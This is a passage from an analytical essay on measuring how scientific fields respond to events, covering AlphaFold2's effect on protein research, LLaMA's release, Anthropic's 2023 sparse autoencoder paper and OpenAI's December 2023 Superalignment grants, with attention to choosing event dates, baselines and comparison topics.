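Deposits rose an estimated 41% more for a fully covered protein than for one with no coverage. Few proteins have coverage near zero, so comparing typical proteins in the top and bottom quarters of coverage is more realistic, and that difference is 14%. The increase came from further structures of proteins that researchers had already solved at least once. For these structures, the estimated difference is 64% between full and no coverage, and 21% between the top and bottom quarters.

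The regression shows a 31% fall in first structures of unsolved proteins for full coverage, but a placebo test with a pretend release in 2016 also produced a significant fall, so part of the decline began before AlphaFold2. The first structures that researchers produced were more often of proteins similar to ones already solved. Mohnen and Gans conclude that AlphaFold2 moved experiments towards existing knowledge.

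Sun, Choi and Yin (2026), in *AI predictions and the expansion of scientific frontiers*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion. They tracked 245,396 structures in the same archive and found that a long decline in the study of novel proteins stopped after the release. The change was concentrated among studies that cite AlphaFold2 and among proteins with high-confidence predictions.

Predictions could also affect biologists who never solve structures themselves. Hill and Stein looked for this effect in 546,646 proteins from a curated database. Only about 8% had an experimental structure before the release, and these served as the comparison group because a prediction added little for them. Papers on the unsolved proteins, excluding those that reported structures, rose by 16–25% relative to papers on the solved ones, and by 35–40% by 2024. Some of this relative gain could come from researchers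 leaving solved proteins. Sun and colleagues studied 248,191 papers that draw on structural knowledge and also found more work on genes without experimental structures.

Hill and Stein used citations to check whether AlphaFold2 caused the shift. By 2024, about 2% of papers on proteins cited one of its three core papers, and the rate was about 50% higher for unsolved proteins than for solved ones. The difference is in the expected direction, but even if none of the citing papers would have existed without AlphaFold2, they would have raised output on unsolved proteins by only about 3%. Hill and Stein suggest that many users don't cite it, and other papers may build on work that used it. Something else may also have been drawing researchers to neglected proteins.

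DeepMind made no predictions for proteins with fewer than 15 amino acids, so Hill and Stein also compared unsolved proteins just above and below that length. Research on the proteins with predictions rose by about 14 times relative to the others. The 95% confidence interval for 2024 runs from 2 times to 200 times, so the result supports a positive effect but leaves its size very uncertain.

### Why the findings differ

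The 41% rise is relative to proteins with no coverage, so it is compatible with a nearly unchanged total count. Suppose researchers deposit 100 structures a year of proteins with full coverage and 100 of proteins with none, and after the release these numbers change to 117 and 83. The total is still 200, but 117 is 41% more than 83. Mohnen and Gans's regression includes a constant for each year, which absorbs any change common to all proteins, so their estimate cannot show whether AlphaFold2 raised total output.

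The studies also cover different periods. Hill and Stein stop in early 2024 because researchers can keep a deposited structure private for up to a year. Mohnen and Gans continue to the end of 2025, and their estimated effect grows throughout, reaching about 84% for total deposits in the last year.

The 41% estimate depends heavily on the adjustments for earlier characteristics. In the raw data, deposits rose most for the proteins with the lowest coverage. Mohnen and Gans attribute this to the spread of cryo-electron microscopy, which helped most with large proteins and proteins in cell membranes, both of which have lower AlphaFold2 confidence scores. This explanation is plausible, but the estimate is wrong if the adjustments don't fully capture the effect of cryo-electron microscopy. The 64% estimate for proteins already in the archive seems more reliable because the raw data and the regression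 show an effect in the same direction.

Part of the dispute about novelty comes from the choice of baseline. Suppose novel proteins' share of structures falls by one percentage point a year, from 20% to 15%, and then stays at 15% for three years after the release. Novelty is then higher than the old trend, which would have reached 12%, but unchanged from the year before the release. If the halt in the decline affected all proteins equally, Mohnen and Gans's regression would attribute it to the year constants, and coverage would appear to have no effect.

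The result also depends on whether a study counts papers or structures. A biologist with a good prediction of an unsolved protein's structure may study the protein without waiting for anyone to solve it. Research on unsolved proteins can therefore grow, as Hill and Stein found, even if experimenters solve no more of them than before.

The studies still conflict on whether good predictions steer researchers towards novel proteins. Sun and colleagues found that the turn towards novel proteins was concentrated where predictions were confident, whereas Mohnen and Gans found that high coverage did not make first structures more likely, and may have made them less likely. Qian, as cited by Hill and Stein, found that within narrow classes of protein, structural biologists moved away from the best-predicted ones. The studies may define novelty differently, and Qian's threshold for a very good prediction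 was a score of 90, not 70. To settle the question, someone would have to apply one definition of novelty to both comparisons.

Sun and colleagues found that studies citing AlphaFold2 involve more novel proteins, but this doesn't establish that AlphaFold2 changed which proteins researchers chose to study. Researchers working on a protein with no solved relative have the most reason to use AlphaFold2, and so to cite it. The link would therefore appear even if AlphaFold2 had not changed anyone's choice.

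In *AI in Science*, Ampudia Vicente and Richardson (2025) used three comparison groups. If estimates from several groups agree, an unusual trend in one group is unlikely to explain the result. But agreement would not rule out a problem common to all three comparisons. For example, Hill and Stein cite work by Yu showing that highly productive structural biologists were more likely to adopt AlphaFold2. These biologists' output might have grown faster than any comparison group's even without AlphaFold2.

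### LLaMA and the weeks before GPT-4

All the AlphaFold2 studies described so far use yearly or quarterly data, or simple counts over long periods. A study of LLaMA looked for a response within days. On 24 February 2023 Meta gave researchers access to the model, including its parameters, the numbers that training produces. Researchers could then adapt the model without paying for the initial training, which costs tens of millions of dollars for the most advanced models.

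Habibi (2025), in *Open Sourcing GPTs*, asked whether LLaMA's release led to more research or merely replaced older models in work that would have happened anyway. He measured activity by contributions, mostly code changes, on the code-sharing website GitHub. He compared about 6,400 people who had contributed to the code for papers on large language models with about 4,800 contributors to 20 popular projects unrelated to AI. He excluded Meta's employees and measured each person's activity against their own average before the release.

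Habibi's main estimates use weekly data. In the first week after the release, the language model researchers' activity fell, which Habibi thinks was because they were trying out the new model instead of working on existing projects. Activity then rose and levelled off after five or six weeks. Excluding the first week, the average increase was 120% relative to the comparison group, or 134% when the estimate allows the groups different linear trends. Activity rose more among academics (135%) than among people in industry (89%), but the difference is only about as large as its standard error.

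OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March, less than three weeks after LLaMA, which could also have prompted a burst of activity. To exclude this effect, Habibi reran the analysis on daily data from 30 days before LLaMA's release to the day before GPT-4's. He again left out the first week, so the response is measured over 11 days, from 3 to 13 March. The estimate was 34%, or 62% with separate trends. One would expect a smaller figure while activity was still climbing. A longer daily plot shows no significant jump after GPT-4's release.

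Although a window like this excludes later events, it can still include delayed responses to earlier ones. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and the language model researchers were already gaining on the comparison group before LLaMA. If some of them had started projects because of ChatGPT, those projects could have reached a busy stage in March. Adjusting for linear trends would not remove that acceleration, because it removes only a steady gain.

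Habibi also checked whether conference deadlines could explain the rise. Of the four he considered, two were in late January, before the release, and one was in late June, after the study ended. Only the NeurIPS deadline on 17 May fell between the release and the end of the study, and activity was just as high the following week, so that deadline probably does not explain the rise in the later weeks. The January deadlines could still affect the daily estimate, because its baseline starts on 25 January. If researchers were resting after a deadline for much of the baseline, a return to normal activity would look like a response to LLaMA.

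The way Habibi chose the language model researchers is a bigger concern. He collected the list of papers in January 2024 and doesn't mention limiting it to papers from before LLaMA. Someone whose first paper on language models came out in autumn 2023 would count as a language model researcher, and might well have been writing its code that spring. The comparison group wasn't selected in an equivalent way. Activity could therefore have risen after February even if LLaMA had no effect, much as first-detection dating can create a rise by itself.

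The 120% figure is also an average of individual percentages, so people who rarely contributed strongly affect it. If one researcher goes from 10 contributions a week to 11 and another from 0.5 to 1.5, the average of their increases is 105%, but their combined output rises only 19%. Habibi estimates an extra 0.78 contributions per person per week. His Poisson estimate is 1.133, which would mean a 13% rise if it is a ratio and about 210% if it is a logarithm, and the table doesn't show which. The ratio seems more likely, because a 210% rise would imply that these researchers had averaged less than one contribution every two weeks. Total activity may therefore have grown much less than 120%.

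### How soon a response appears

The earliest responses came from people who could use the release in work they had already begun. Researchers apply molecular replacement after collecting X-ray data, so a team with unsolved data could try a prediction as soon as DeepMind posted it. New experiments took longer. According to Hill and Stein, the median time from collecting data to depositing a structure is 11 months, and the structure typically becomes public 5 months after that. At that pace, a team that collected its data in July 2021 would have had a public structure around November 2022. Mohnen and Gans date structures by when they became public, and the first significant rise they find in additional structures of already solved proteins is in 2023.

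Under the model of project starts, the first alignment papers should appear once short projects begun after a result are finished. But when a laboratory also releases a usable tool, researchers can adopt it in half-finished projects, and the first papers may appear sooner than any project begun after the release could finish. An analyst who ignored this might mistake those early papers for evidence that the news had leaked.

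Response times also differ between kinds of research that use the same tool. In Hill and Stein's data, the number of papers on protein function shifted first. Papers on disease, protein interactions and two other subjects began to shift only around 2023, but by 2024 their relative increases were 60–100%, compared with 16% for papers on function. Early drug testing had not shifted detectably by the end of 2024. A study ending in 2022 would have missed most of these changes.

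A count of papers by topic may miss some responses to a release. *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion* (2026), which tracked ideas in structural biology papers from 2010 to 2025, suggests that AlphaFold generated new concepts only in a fairly small computational community. More widely, it revived old ideas that researchers had nearly abandoned. A crystallographer who starts from a predicted structure may still publish on the same subject as before. Similarly, alignment researchers could adopt a method from another agenda without moving to it, and a classifier that assigns each paper to one topic might miss this.

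Records of how people work can reveal such use earlier than papers do. For proteins, the archive's entries list the starting structure. For machine learning, a code repository shows when someone first imported a new tool or downloaded a released model. These records are better evidence than the total activity Habibi counted, which increases whatever a researcher is working on. In the two months between Anthropic's October 2023 monosemanticity paper and OpenAI's grants, few new projects could have led to a paper, but many researchers could have started writing code. Some would only have been trying the method, so an analyst would still need the later papers to see who kept using it.

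## Anthropic's October 2023 monosemanticity paper

Anthropic's paper comes closest of the three alignment events to a pure result event, because it reported a finding without offering researchers funding. But the method had already been public for about ten months and several outsiders had tried it, so an analyst first has to decide when the news came out.

### From neurons to features

A language model contains many small units called neurons. For each token (a word or piece of a word) that the model reads, every neuron produces a number called its activation. Most neurons respond to more than one kind of thing, so researchers can't tell what a model is representing just by checking which neurons are active. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes one neuron that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Researchers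 call such a neuron polysemantic, and a unit that responds to only one kind of thing monosemantic.

A likely cause is superposition. A model may need to represent many more features (properties of text) than it has neurons. It can do this by giving each feature its own combination of neurons. The combinations overlap, but only a few features are active at any moment, so they rarely interfere with each other.

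Neurons can also be polysemantic without superposition, as Bricken and colleagues show with a small example. Four equally common kinds of text, A to D, each have their own correct next token. The model has one neuron, which is either on or off. The model's loss is the average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability it assigns to the correct token. If the neuron turns on only for A, the correct token gets a probability of 1 for A and $\tfrac{1}{3}$ for the other three kinds, so the loss is $\tfrac{3}{4}\ln 3 \approx 0.82$. If the neuron turns on for both A and B, the correct token always gets a probability of $\tfrac{1}{2}$, and the loss is $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. Training lowers the loss, so it favours the neuron that mixes A and B. Partly for this reason, the team stopped trying to build models with monosemantic neurons and looked for features inside an ordinary trained model.

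They used a sparse autoencoder (SAE), which turns a list of activations $x$ into feature activations $f_i$ and then tries to rebuild $x$ from them:

$$f_i = \max\big(0,\; w_i \cdot (x - b) + c_i\big), \qquad \hat{x} = b + \sum_i f_i\, d_i$$

Here $d_i$ is the combination of neurons that represents feature $i$, and training sets all of $w_i$, $c_i$, $b$ and $d_i$ to minimise

$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

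The first term penalises poor reconstruction. The second penalises feature activity, which pushes the SAE to rebuild each $x$ from only a few features.

Bricken and colleagues applied this to a one-layer language model with 512 neurons. They trained SAEs of various sizes on 8 billion sets of activations and looked most closely at one with 4,096 features. One of its features responds to Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the training text but 81% of the tokens on which the feature is active. When the team switched the feature off, the model got worse at predicting Arabic text. The neuron that best matched the feature's activity responded to a mixture of non-English languages, so someone studying only neurons would have missed the feature.

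To check whether such features were typical, one of the researchers rated 162 features and neurons without knowing which was which. The median score was 12 for features and 0 for neurons, where 0 meant that he could not guess what the neuron represented. When the team replaced the layer's activations with the SAE's reconstruction, the model kept 79% of the improvement in prediction that the layer provides. The team advises caution about this figure because explaining the rest might take far more features.

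The team also trained an SAE on a copy of the model with shuffled weights. Many of this SAE's features responded to single tokens, but few of the others made sense, which suggested that the original features reflected something the model had learned. This evidence looked weaker after Heap and colleagues (2025) found, in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, that the usual measures of SAE quality were broadly similar for random and trained models. But an event study of 2023 has to go by what researchers believed at the time, when the check favoured SAEs.

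### What was public before October 2023

In 2022, Anthropic's *Toy Models of Superposition* described the problem and proposed three ways to solve it. One was dictionary learning, the family of methods that includes SAEs. That December, Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge posted an interim report from the company Conjecture, *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*. They generated artificial activations from known features and found that a simple SAE could recover those features. Their results on a real language model were unclear, but they published early so that others could start work in parallel.

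The follow-up was slow. Sharkey, Braun and Millidge did most of their further work in January and February 2023, according to their *Minor sparse coding update*. They posted the slides on 30 April, so even a rough update took at least two months to appear. *Replication: Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Toy Models* (2023), the first outside replication on the forum LessWrong, dates from June. It came with public code because Conjecture's was proprietary, and it mentions two more replications, one by Trenton Bricken at Anthropic.

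Anthropic had announced its plans by then. In *Circuits Updates — May 2023* (2023), which Anthropic dates to 24 May, its interpretability team wrote that it was focusing on dictionary learning and building the infrastructure for a large study. The team credited Sharkey's group and said it had not yet seen convincing results. At least one outsider was already acting on such hints. The undated Substack note *Sparse Dictionary Learning and Transformer Interpretability* describes adapting existing dictionary-learning code to new models and says Anthropic had been "teasing" this line of research for a year. The note was probably written before October, since it describes Anthropic's public results as limited to toy models.

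*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues) reported much the same finding in September 2023 as Anthropic did in October. None of the team listed an Anthropic affiliation, and they used models with 70 million and 410 million parameters, both much larger than Anthropic's. Three days after Anthropic's paper appeared, a co-author compared the two in *Comparing Anthropic's Dictionary Learning to Ours*. Both teams had followed the interim report, and he thought each had been pleasantly surprised to learn of the other. Anthropic trained its sparse autoencoders on 8 billion tokens, compared with 10 million in the September paper.

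The method predates Anthropic's paper, which is dated 4 October and was announced by the company the next day. The paper added much more detailed evidence, practical advice on training SAEs, and the backing of a well-known laboratory.

### Counting SAE work

Nobody seems to have published a sound monthly count of SAE papers for 2022 to 2026. The closest substitute is a list of LessWrong posts that users have tagged *Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs)*. The table groups 170 posts that carried the tag on 24 April 2026 by month of posting.

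| | Jan | Feb | Mar | Apr | May | Jun | Jul | Aug | Sep | Oct | Nov | Dec |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2023 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| 2024 | 3 | 4 | 10 | 11 | 2 | 9 | 17 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 4 | 7 |
| 2025 | 5 | 8 | 4 | 5 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| 2026 | 0 | 4 | 2 | 3 | | | | | | | | |

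These numbers are only a rough guide. Tagging is voluntary, and the tag's description dates from April 2024, so users probably tagged earlier posts retroactively and may have missed some. The list mixes full studies with tutorials and links, and it includes one Google DeepMind update twice, as a summary and in full. The fall in 2025 could mean that researchers lost interest in SAEs or moved from forum posts to papers.

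A proper series would start from preprints, dated by their first version. Searching only for "sparse autoencoder" would not work because the term is much older than this line of research. *Methodological disaster zone* (Christopher Potts, 2026) traces it to course notes from 2011. Early work in the current line also used other names, such as "sparse coding" and "dictionary learning", so the search would miss some of it and exaggerate the later growth. It would also exaggerate the decline, because by 2025 some researchers had moved on to the closely related transcoders and crosscoders.

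The analyst could search titles and abstracts for these terms and "monosemantic", each combined with "language model", "transformer" or "activations". A classifier would then keep only papers that train or use such a method on a neural network's activations, with the usual checks by hand.

The September 2023 preprint appeared at the ICLR conference in 2024 (Huben, Cunningham and colleagues, 2024), with its authors listed in a different order and one under a different surname. A program that matched papers by first author and year would count it twice.

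The series should also record whether each paper improves SAEs, uses them or criticises them. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) compared ordinary SAEs with versions that had some components fixed at random values or kept close to them. The partly random versions did almost as well on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90) and on editing a model's behaviour (0.73 against 0.72). A count of SAE papers would include this one, so the total could keep rising while confidence in the method fell.

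### How the choice of date changes the leads

The next table shows the number of forum posts around four possible event dates. These are raw counts, not estimated leads and lags, because there is no comparison topic.

| Month 0 | Months −12 to −7 | Months −6 to −1 | Months 0 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2022 (interim report) | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| May 2023 (Anthropic's update) | 0 | 2 | 13 |
| September 2023 (outside preprint) | 1 | 6 | 20 |
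| October 2023 (Anthropic's paper) | 1 | 10 | 26 |

With October as the event, posts rise from 1 to 10 in the year before it and then to 26. The leads would show a steep rise before the event unless a comparison topic had also grown tenfold. Posts grew by a smaller percentage after Anthropic's paper than before it, although a count of one is a poor base for a percentage.

The leads seem flatter with the earlier dates only because there were almost no posts to count. If a topic has no posts in either half-year, the analyst can't tell whether it was growing at the same rate as others. A monthly regression with September as the event would fail because its baseline month, August 2023, has no posts, so percentage changes from it can't be calculated.

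In an invented example, a topic large enough to measure would have had 10 papers a month without any news, and the number of papers on its comparison topic stays constant. Anthropic's May update prompts 10 projects, all begun in June, and its October paper prompts 10 more in each of October, November and December. As in the earlier example, 20% of projects finish after three months, 50% after six and 30% after nine.

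If the analyst dates the event from October, the baseline month is September, when two of the June projects lead to papers. This raises the baseline from 10 papers to 12, so the earlier leads are $\ln(10/12) = -0.18$. The October result prompts its first two papers in January 2024, but that month's total is also 12, so there appears to be no effect. April's 15 papers look like a 25% rise, but the true rise is 50%. Dating the event from May makes all the leads zero, but the analyst would then attribute all 40 extra papers to the May update, when 30 of them came from the October result. Dating it from September also makes the leads zero, but papers rise by 20% in month 0, before anyone could have finished a project begun that month.

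The date a researcher acted on probably depended on how closely they followed the field. People who read the forum and could write their own code had enough to start in December 2022, and a few did by the following summer. Most others probably waited for stronger evidence or had not heard of the method. The LessWrong post linking to Anthropic's paper has a vote score of 289, compared with 159 for the September preprint, which is weak evidence that Anthropic's paper reached more people.

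October 2023 is therefore the best main date for researchers in general, provided the baseline comes from before December 2022 and the months in between are treated as partial exposure. Since there were hardly any SAE papers in that baseline, the outcome should be the share of interpretability papers that use SAEs, measured in percentage points. A rise from 1% to 15% is a clear change, but expressing it as fifteenfold growth makes the result depend heavily on one or two early papers. The analyst could also compare people who had worked on SAEs by September 2023 with other interpretability researchers. If the main news came in October, mainly the second group should have changed direction afterwards.

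### Comparison topics within interpretability

Supervised probing seems the best comparison topic. A probe is a simple classifier trained on a model's activations to detect a chosen property, such as whether a sentence is in French. Probing requires similar skills to SAE research and uses the same models, and researchers were doing it well before 2023. Its main weakness as a comparison is that some probing researchers probably switched to SAEs. To see how much this matters, the analyst could count how many of the people who had published on probing by 2022 later switched.

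Attribution methods, which estimate how much each part of an input contributed to the output, are a useful second comparison. Their literature is larger and older, so fewer of their researchers are likely to have switched. Much of it concerns images, so the analyst should keep only the papers on language models. If probing and attribution give different estimates, the analyst should report the range.

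Activation patching is less suitable. Researchers using it copy internal activations from one run of a model into another to see which ones change the output. Anthropic singled it out in May 2023 as an active area, so it may have been growing unusually fast. Cunningham and colleagues also used it to test their SAE features, so an SAE boom could produce more patching papers. Automated interpretability, in which a language model writes descriptions of neurons or features, should be left out entirely. Both of the autumn 2023 papers used it to score their features, so demand for it would probably rise with SAE research.

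### Why SAE work grew

The simplest explanation is that the result persuaded people. LessWrong lists an open replication that Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, posted on 23 October 2023, 19 days after the paper's date. By April 2024, the main goals of Google DeepMind's interpretability team were to scale SAEs to larger models and study their basic science, and the team was also replicating ideas from Anthropic's monthly updates. An outside grant is unlikely to explain a company team's choices, so this is good evidence that some people responded to the research itself. If this explanation is right, replications should appear within weeks and larger projects one completion lag later. The forum counts fit this pattern, with two to four posts a month from October to February, then 10 in March and 11 in April.

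Open tools would produce a similar rise in the spring. Sam Marks released trained SAEs and code in December 2023, Joseph Bloom released SAEs for the small model GPT-2 in February 2024, and Neuronpedia, a website for browsing features, followed in March. If tools mattered, work should increase after each release and concentrate on the models that release covered. They probably mattered most for large models. Korznikov and colleagues trained an SAE in about 12 hours on one processor, which many researchers could do, but Potts estimates that the computing for Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's large collection of SAEs, cost $210,000–350,000. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, 2025) compares hundreds of open SAEs that other researchers could use without training their own.

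The forum's busiest month was July 2024, with 17 posts. SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 model were released in early access on the 19th of that month, but nine of the posts came before then. A better test would record which SAEs each paper used. People also built many of the tools because Anthropic's paper had impressed them, so adjusting for the availability of tools would remove some of the paper's own effect.

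Mentoring programmes and prominent advocates may also have helped spread the method. Hoagy Cunningham's affiliations on the September preprint include MATS, a programme that pairs new alignment researchers with mentors. Adrià Garriga-Alonso, an interpretability researcher, writes in *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising* that much of the method's popularity came from Nanda's charisma and the number of young people he mentored. If so, papers should cluster towards the end of each programme cohort, with many first-time authors and a few recurring mentors. To test this with the forum list, an analyst would need to know who mentored whom. The analyst would also need to know what applicants wanted to study before they were matched, since a student may choose a mentor because of an existing interest in SAEs.

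There is less evidence on jobs. Anthropic's interpretability team said in its January 2024 update that it had grown, and in April Anthropic advertised open roles in a field it called small but "growing quite quickly". Papers by people hired through the April advertisement would probably not appear before the autumn. Applicants could respond sooner by posting SAE work to show their skills, which would look much like work done out of enthusiasm for the result. To help tell the two apart, the analyst could check whether these people kept working on SAEs after taking a different job.

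Only grants from older programmes could explain the earliest growth. OpenAI's grant call, which named interpretability, came ten weeks after Anthropic's paper, when people had already been posting SAE replications for six months. Any effect of the grants should appear one completion lag after the awards, mainly among recipients.

The later lags are harder to interpret because more results arrived in the meantime. In May 2024, month 7 after the October paper, Anthropic reported SAE features from Claude 3 Sonnet, one of its commercial models. It also briefly released a version of Claude that kept mentioning the Golden Gate Bridge because the team had amplified a feature for it. The forum list has 33 posts for the six months through May and 63 for the six months after. Some of the later posts must have come from projects begun before May, but crediting all 63 to the October paper would almost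 certainly overstate its effect.

Some researchers thought the enthusiasm went well beyond the evidence. Potts says people equated interpretability with SAEs from about 23 May 2024 to late March 2025. In August 2024 he objected publicly that no record of empirical successes justified such a focus. He also argues that in a field with few agreed benchmarks, popular groups get attention whatever they do, and that critical evaluations of SAEs had little influence until insiders also criticized them. Potts works on rival methods and helped create a benchmark on which SAEs did badly, so he is not a neutral observer, but his claim is testable.

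If Anthropic's reputation drove the response, researchers should have built on its paper far more than on the September preprint, which had a similar finding. The two came out too close together for monthly counts to separate their effects, so the analyst would have to trace which paper's code and training methods later projects used. Even a large difference would not show that reputation was the cause, because Anthropic's evidence was also more extensive.

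Garriga-Alonso agrees that there was a bubble but considers the later reaction an overcorrection. He thinks SAEs already work fairly well and could improve a lot. Both views allow that people may have been responding to the result, since they can be persuaded by a finding and still overrate it. But if Potts is even partly right, the growth of 2024 is weaker evidence of SAEs' promise than the number of people involved would suggest.

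The reversal came on 26 March 2025, when a Google DeepMind team published a negative result and a change of priorities in the same post, *Negative Results for SAEs On Downstream Tasks and Deprioritising SAE Research* (Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2025). The team had tested whether SAEs could help detect harmful requests to a chatbot. Ordinary probes were nearly perfect, even on unfamiliar kinds of request, while probes limited to about 20 SAE features did distinctly worse. The team announced that it would do less fundamental research on SAEs and speculated that the field had over-invested in them. It called the probing result disheartening but not enough on its own to justify the change, which also drew on negative findings by other groups. Someone who dropped SAEs that spring may have found the evidence convincing, or may have expected less mentoring, fewer tools and fewer jobs after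 a major team stepped back. Both explanations have the same month 0, so the date cannot separate them, though comparing people who depended on the team with people who did not might help. The size of the combined effect is also uncertain, because forum posts were already falling and another major interpretability study, Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, came out one day after the DeepMind post. Forum posts fell from 38 in the third quarter of 2024 to 17 in the first quarter of 2025 and 12 in the second.

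## OpenAI's December 2023 Superalignment grants

OpenAI announced its grant programme, which should be the funding event among the three, on 14 December 2023, the same day it published a research result on the first topic in its call for proposals. An analyst therefore cannot use the announcement date to determine whether later papers followed the result or the funding.

### The terms of the call

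OpenAI announced in *Superalignment Fast Grants* that it was partnering with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, to give $10 million for technical research on aligning superhuman AI systems. Academic laboratories, nonprofits and individual researchers could apply for between $100,000 and $2 million. Graduate students could apply for a one-year fellowship worth $150,000, half as a stipend and half for compute and research costs. Applicants needed no experience in alignment, and OpenAI was looking for people new to the field.

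The call's three main directions were weak-to-strong generalization, which concerns how a strong model behaves when a weaker supervisor trains it; interpretability; and scalable oversight, which uses AI systems to help people judge the outputs of other AI systems. OpenAI also listed honesty, adversarial robustness, evaluations and a few other topics, ending with "and more". That ending left hardly any alignment topic clearly outside the call, so comparing named topics with omitted ones would not work well here.

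Applications closed on 18 February 2024, according to OpenAI's page of further details. OpenAI promised replies within four weeks, by 17 March, and aimed to transfer the money within a month of preliminary approval. Recipients should therefore have had it by about 17 April, four months after the announcement. That is much faster than the NIH career award described earlier, which could take eleven months from the start of writing the application. OpenAI expected recipients to make their results public at the end of the grant, so a one-year fellow paid in April 2024 could have published nothing until spring 2025 and still met the terms.

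### The weak-to-strong result

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied a problem that would arise if AI systems became much more capable than people. Developers now train chatbots partly on human judgements of their answers, but people may be unable to judge the work of a superhuman system. The OpenAI team used a small model as a stand-in for the human supervisor. They trained the small model on a task, had it label new examples, and trained a much larger model on those labels, mistakes included. For comparison, they also trained the larger model on correct labels. They then calculated the performance gap recovered (PGR):

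$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student's accuracy} - \text{supervisor's accuracy}}{\text{accuracy with correct labels} - \text{supervisor's accuracy}}$$

If the supervisor scores 60%, the student 75% and the same large model trained on correct labels 90%, the PGR is 15/30, or 50%. A student that copied its supervisor would have a PGR of zero.

The students nearly always beat their supervisors. On 22 language tasks, the largest model recovered a median of about 25% of the gap when the smallest model supervised it. This rose to nearly 80% when the team changed the training to reward the student for confidence in its own answers, even where they contradicted the labels. Results were weaker on chess puzzles, where students recovered almost none of the gap with the smallest supervisors. They were also weaker on the data OpenAI used to teach ChatGPT which answers people prefer, the task closest to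 how developers align chatbots, where students usually recovered about 10%. Burns and colleagues describe their methods as proofs of concept. They also warn that a superhuman model might be better at imitating human errors than their large models were at imitating the errors of small ones, which would make the real problem harder.

The experiments were cheap to imitate because they need neither human participants nor the most advanced models, and OpenAI released code for them. A researcher convinced by the result could therefore start similar work that December without a grant. Grants should matter more for work that needs paid human evaluators or very large models.

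### One date for the paper, the code and the money

OpenAI announced a paper, code and the grants together in *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023), a post dated 14 December. It wrote that it was especially keen to support research related to the paper. Aschenbrenner (2023), who co-wrote the paper and contributed to the grants announcement, also dates the grants' launch to 14 December in *Superalignment Fast Grants*.

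In the event-study regression, months since the result and months since the call would be identical variables, so the regression could estimate only their combined effect, regardless of the number of papers in the sample. That estimate would also include the effect of the released code.

Collin Burns previewed the paper for machine learning researchers a few days before the announcement, in the talk *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. He told them to expect more than $2 million in prizes for work building on the paper and $7 million in grants. OpenAI later dropped the prizes and moved the money into the grants. The few days' lead hardly matters in monthly data, but the talk shows that even this early audience learned of the result and the money together.

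OpenAI had already named scalable oversight, generalization and automated interpretability in *Introducing Superalignment*, its July 2023 statement of the team's plans. A researcher hoping for a job or a grant could have moved towards these topics that summer, so the analyst should take the baseline from before July 2023, or at least check whether work on them sped up between July and December.

OpenAI had a second call open that winter. *OpenAI research grants* (2023), a notice from the University of Maryland, Baltimore County (UMBC), lists grants of $10,000 to $100,000 for three- to eight-month research projects on AI agents and ways of making them safer. Applications closed on 20 January 2024. An analyst could easily include work from these projects in a count of alignment papers, and could mistakenly credit it to the Superalignment grants.

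### Who received the money

OpenAI does not appear to have published a full list of winners. The University of Virginia's *UVA professor receives OpenAI grant to inform next-generation AI systems* reports that the programme funded 50 of 2,700 proposals, or 1.9%. If OpenAI awarded all $10 million, the average grant was $200,000.

The best available list comes from the tax return of OpenAI's nonprofit organisation. Kindora's *Apply for Support for Community-Led Hackathons*, a page in a grants database, reproduces the nonprofit's grants despite its title. It shows 14 payments labelled as Superalignment research grants:

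| Recipient | Amount |
|---|---|
| Carnegie Mellon University | $950,000 |
| University of California, Berkeley | $950,000 |
| Stanford University | $524,000 |
| Harvard University | $518,000 |
| Princeton University | $420,000 |
| EleutherAI | $250,000 |
| Toyota Technological Institute, Chicago | $230,000 |
| University of Virginia | $200,000 |
| University of Texas at Austin | $180,000 |
| University of Michigan (two payments) | $170,000 and $102,000 |
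| Cornell University | $150,000 |
| University of Pennsylvania | $150,000 |
| Washington University in St. Louis | $133,000 |

These payments almost certainly belong to 2024, although Kindora dates them to 2025. Grantable's *OpenAI Foundation fka OpenAI Inc*, from another grants database, lists 22 grants totalling $7.6 million for 2024, the same number and total as Kindora's 2025 list. The return itself, OpenAI's *Form 990* (2025), is signed 17 November 2025, 20 months after replies to applicants were due. Anyone studying the grants before then would have had to rely on recipients' announcements.

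The 14 payments come to $4.9 million, about half of the programme. Schmidt may have paid much of the rest. A commenter on Yadav's Effective Altruism Forum post about the call wrote that at least half the money came from Schmidt Futures, his philanthropic organisation, but gave no source. If each payment went to one winning proposal, the other 36 winners shared about $5.1 million, an average of about $141,000 each. This is close to the $150,000 student fellowship, so many of these winners may have been students. Students would be hard to trace, because their papers list their university whether or not OpenAI paid for the work.

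Two universities announced what their awards were for. At the University of Virginia, Yu Meng planned to study how models can learn from incomplete or inconsistently labelled data, and to compare training data from people with training data from AI systems, which is close to the weak-to-strong problem. The University of Oxford's *Oxford Engineers Secure Prestigious OpenAI Grant for AI research* (2024) describes an interpretability project based on doctoral student Constantin Venhoff's research agenda. A paper from the Oxford project could belong to two events at once. If Anthropic's October paper contributed to Venhoff's interest in interpretability, OpenAI's grant funded a response to Anthropic's result.

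A press release about the Virginia grant is dated 18 September 2024, and Oxford's announcement followed on 13 November, six and eight months after replies were due. Both universities described the research as still to come. Either the money reached them later than OpenAI planned or they were slow to publicise it. The difference matters because a six-month project would produce a paper in October 2024 if it began in April, but in March 2025 if it began in September. The tax return gives only the year of payment, so the analyst would have to ask recipients when their money arrived.

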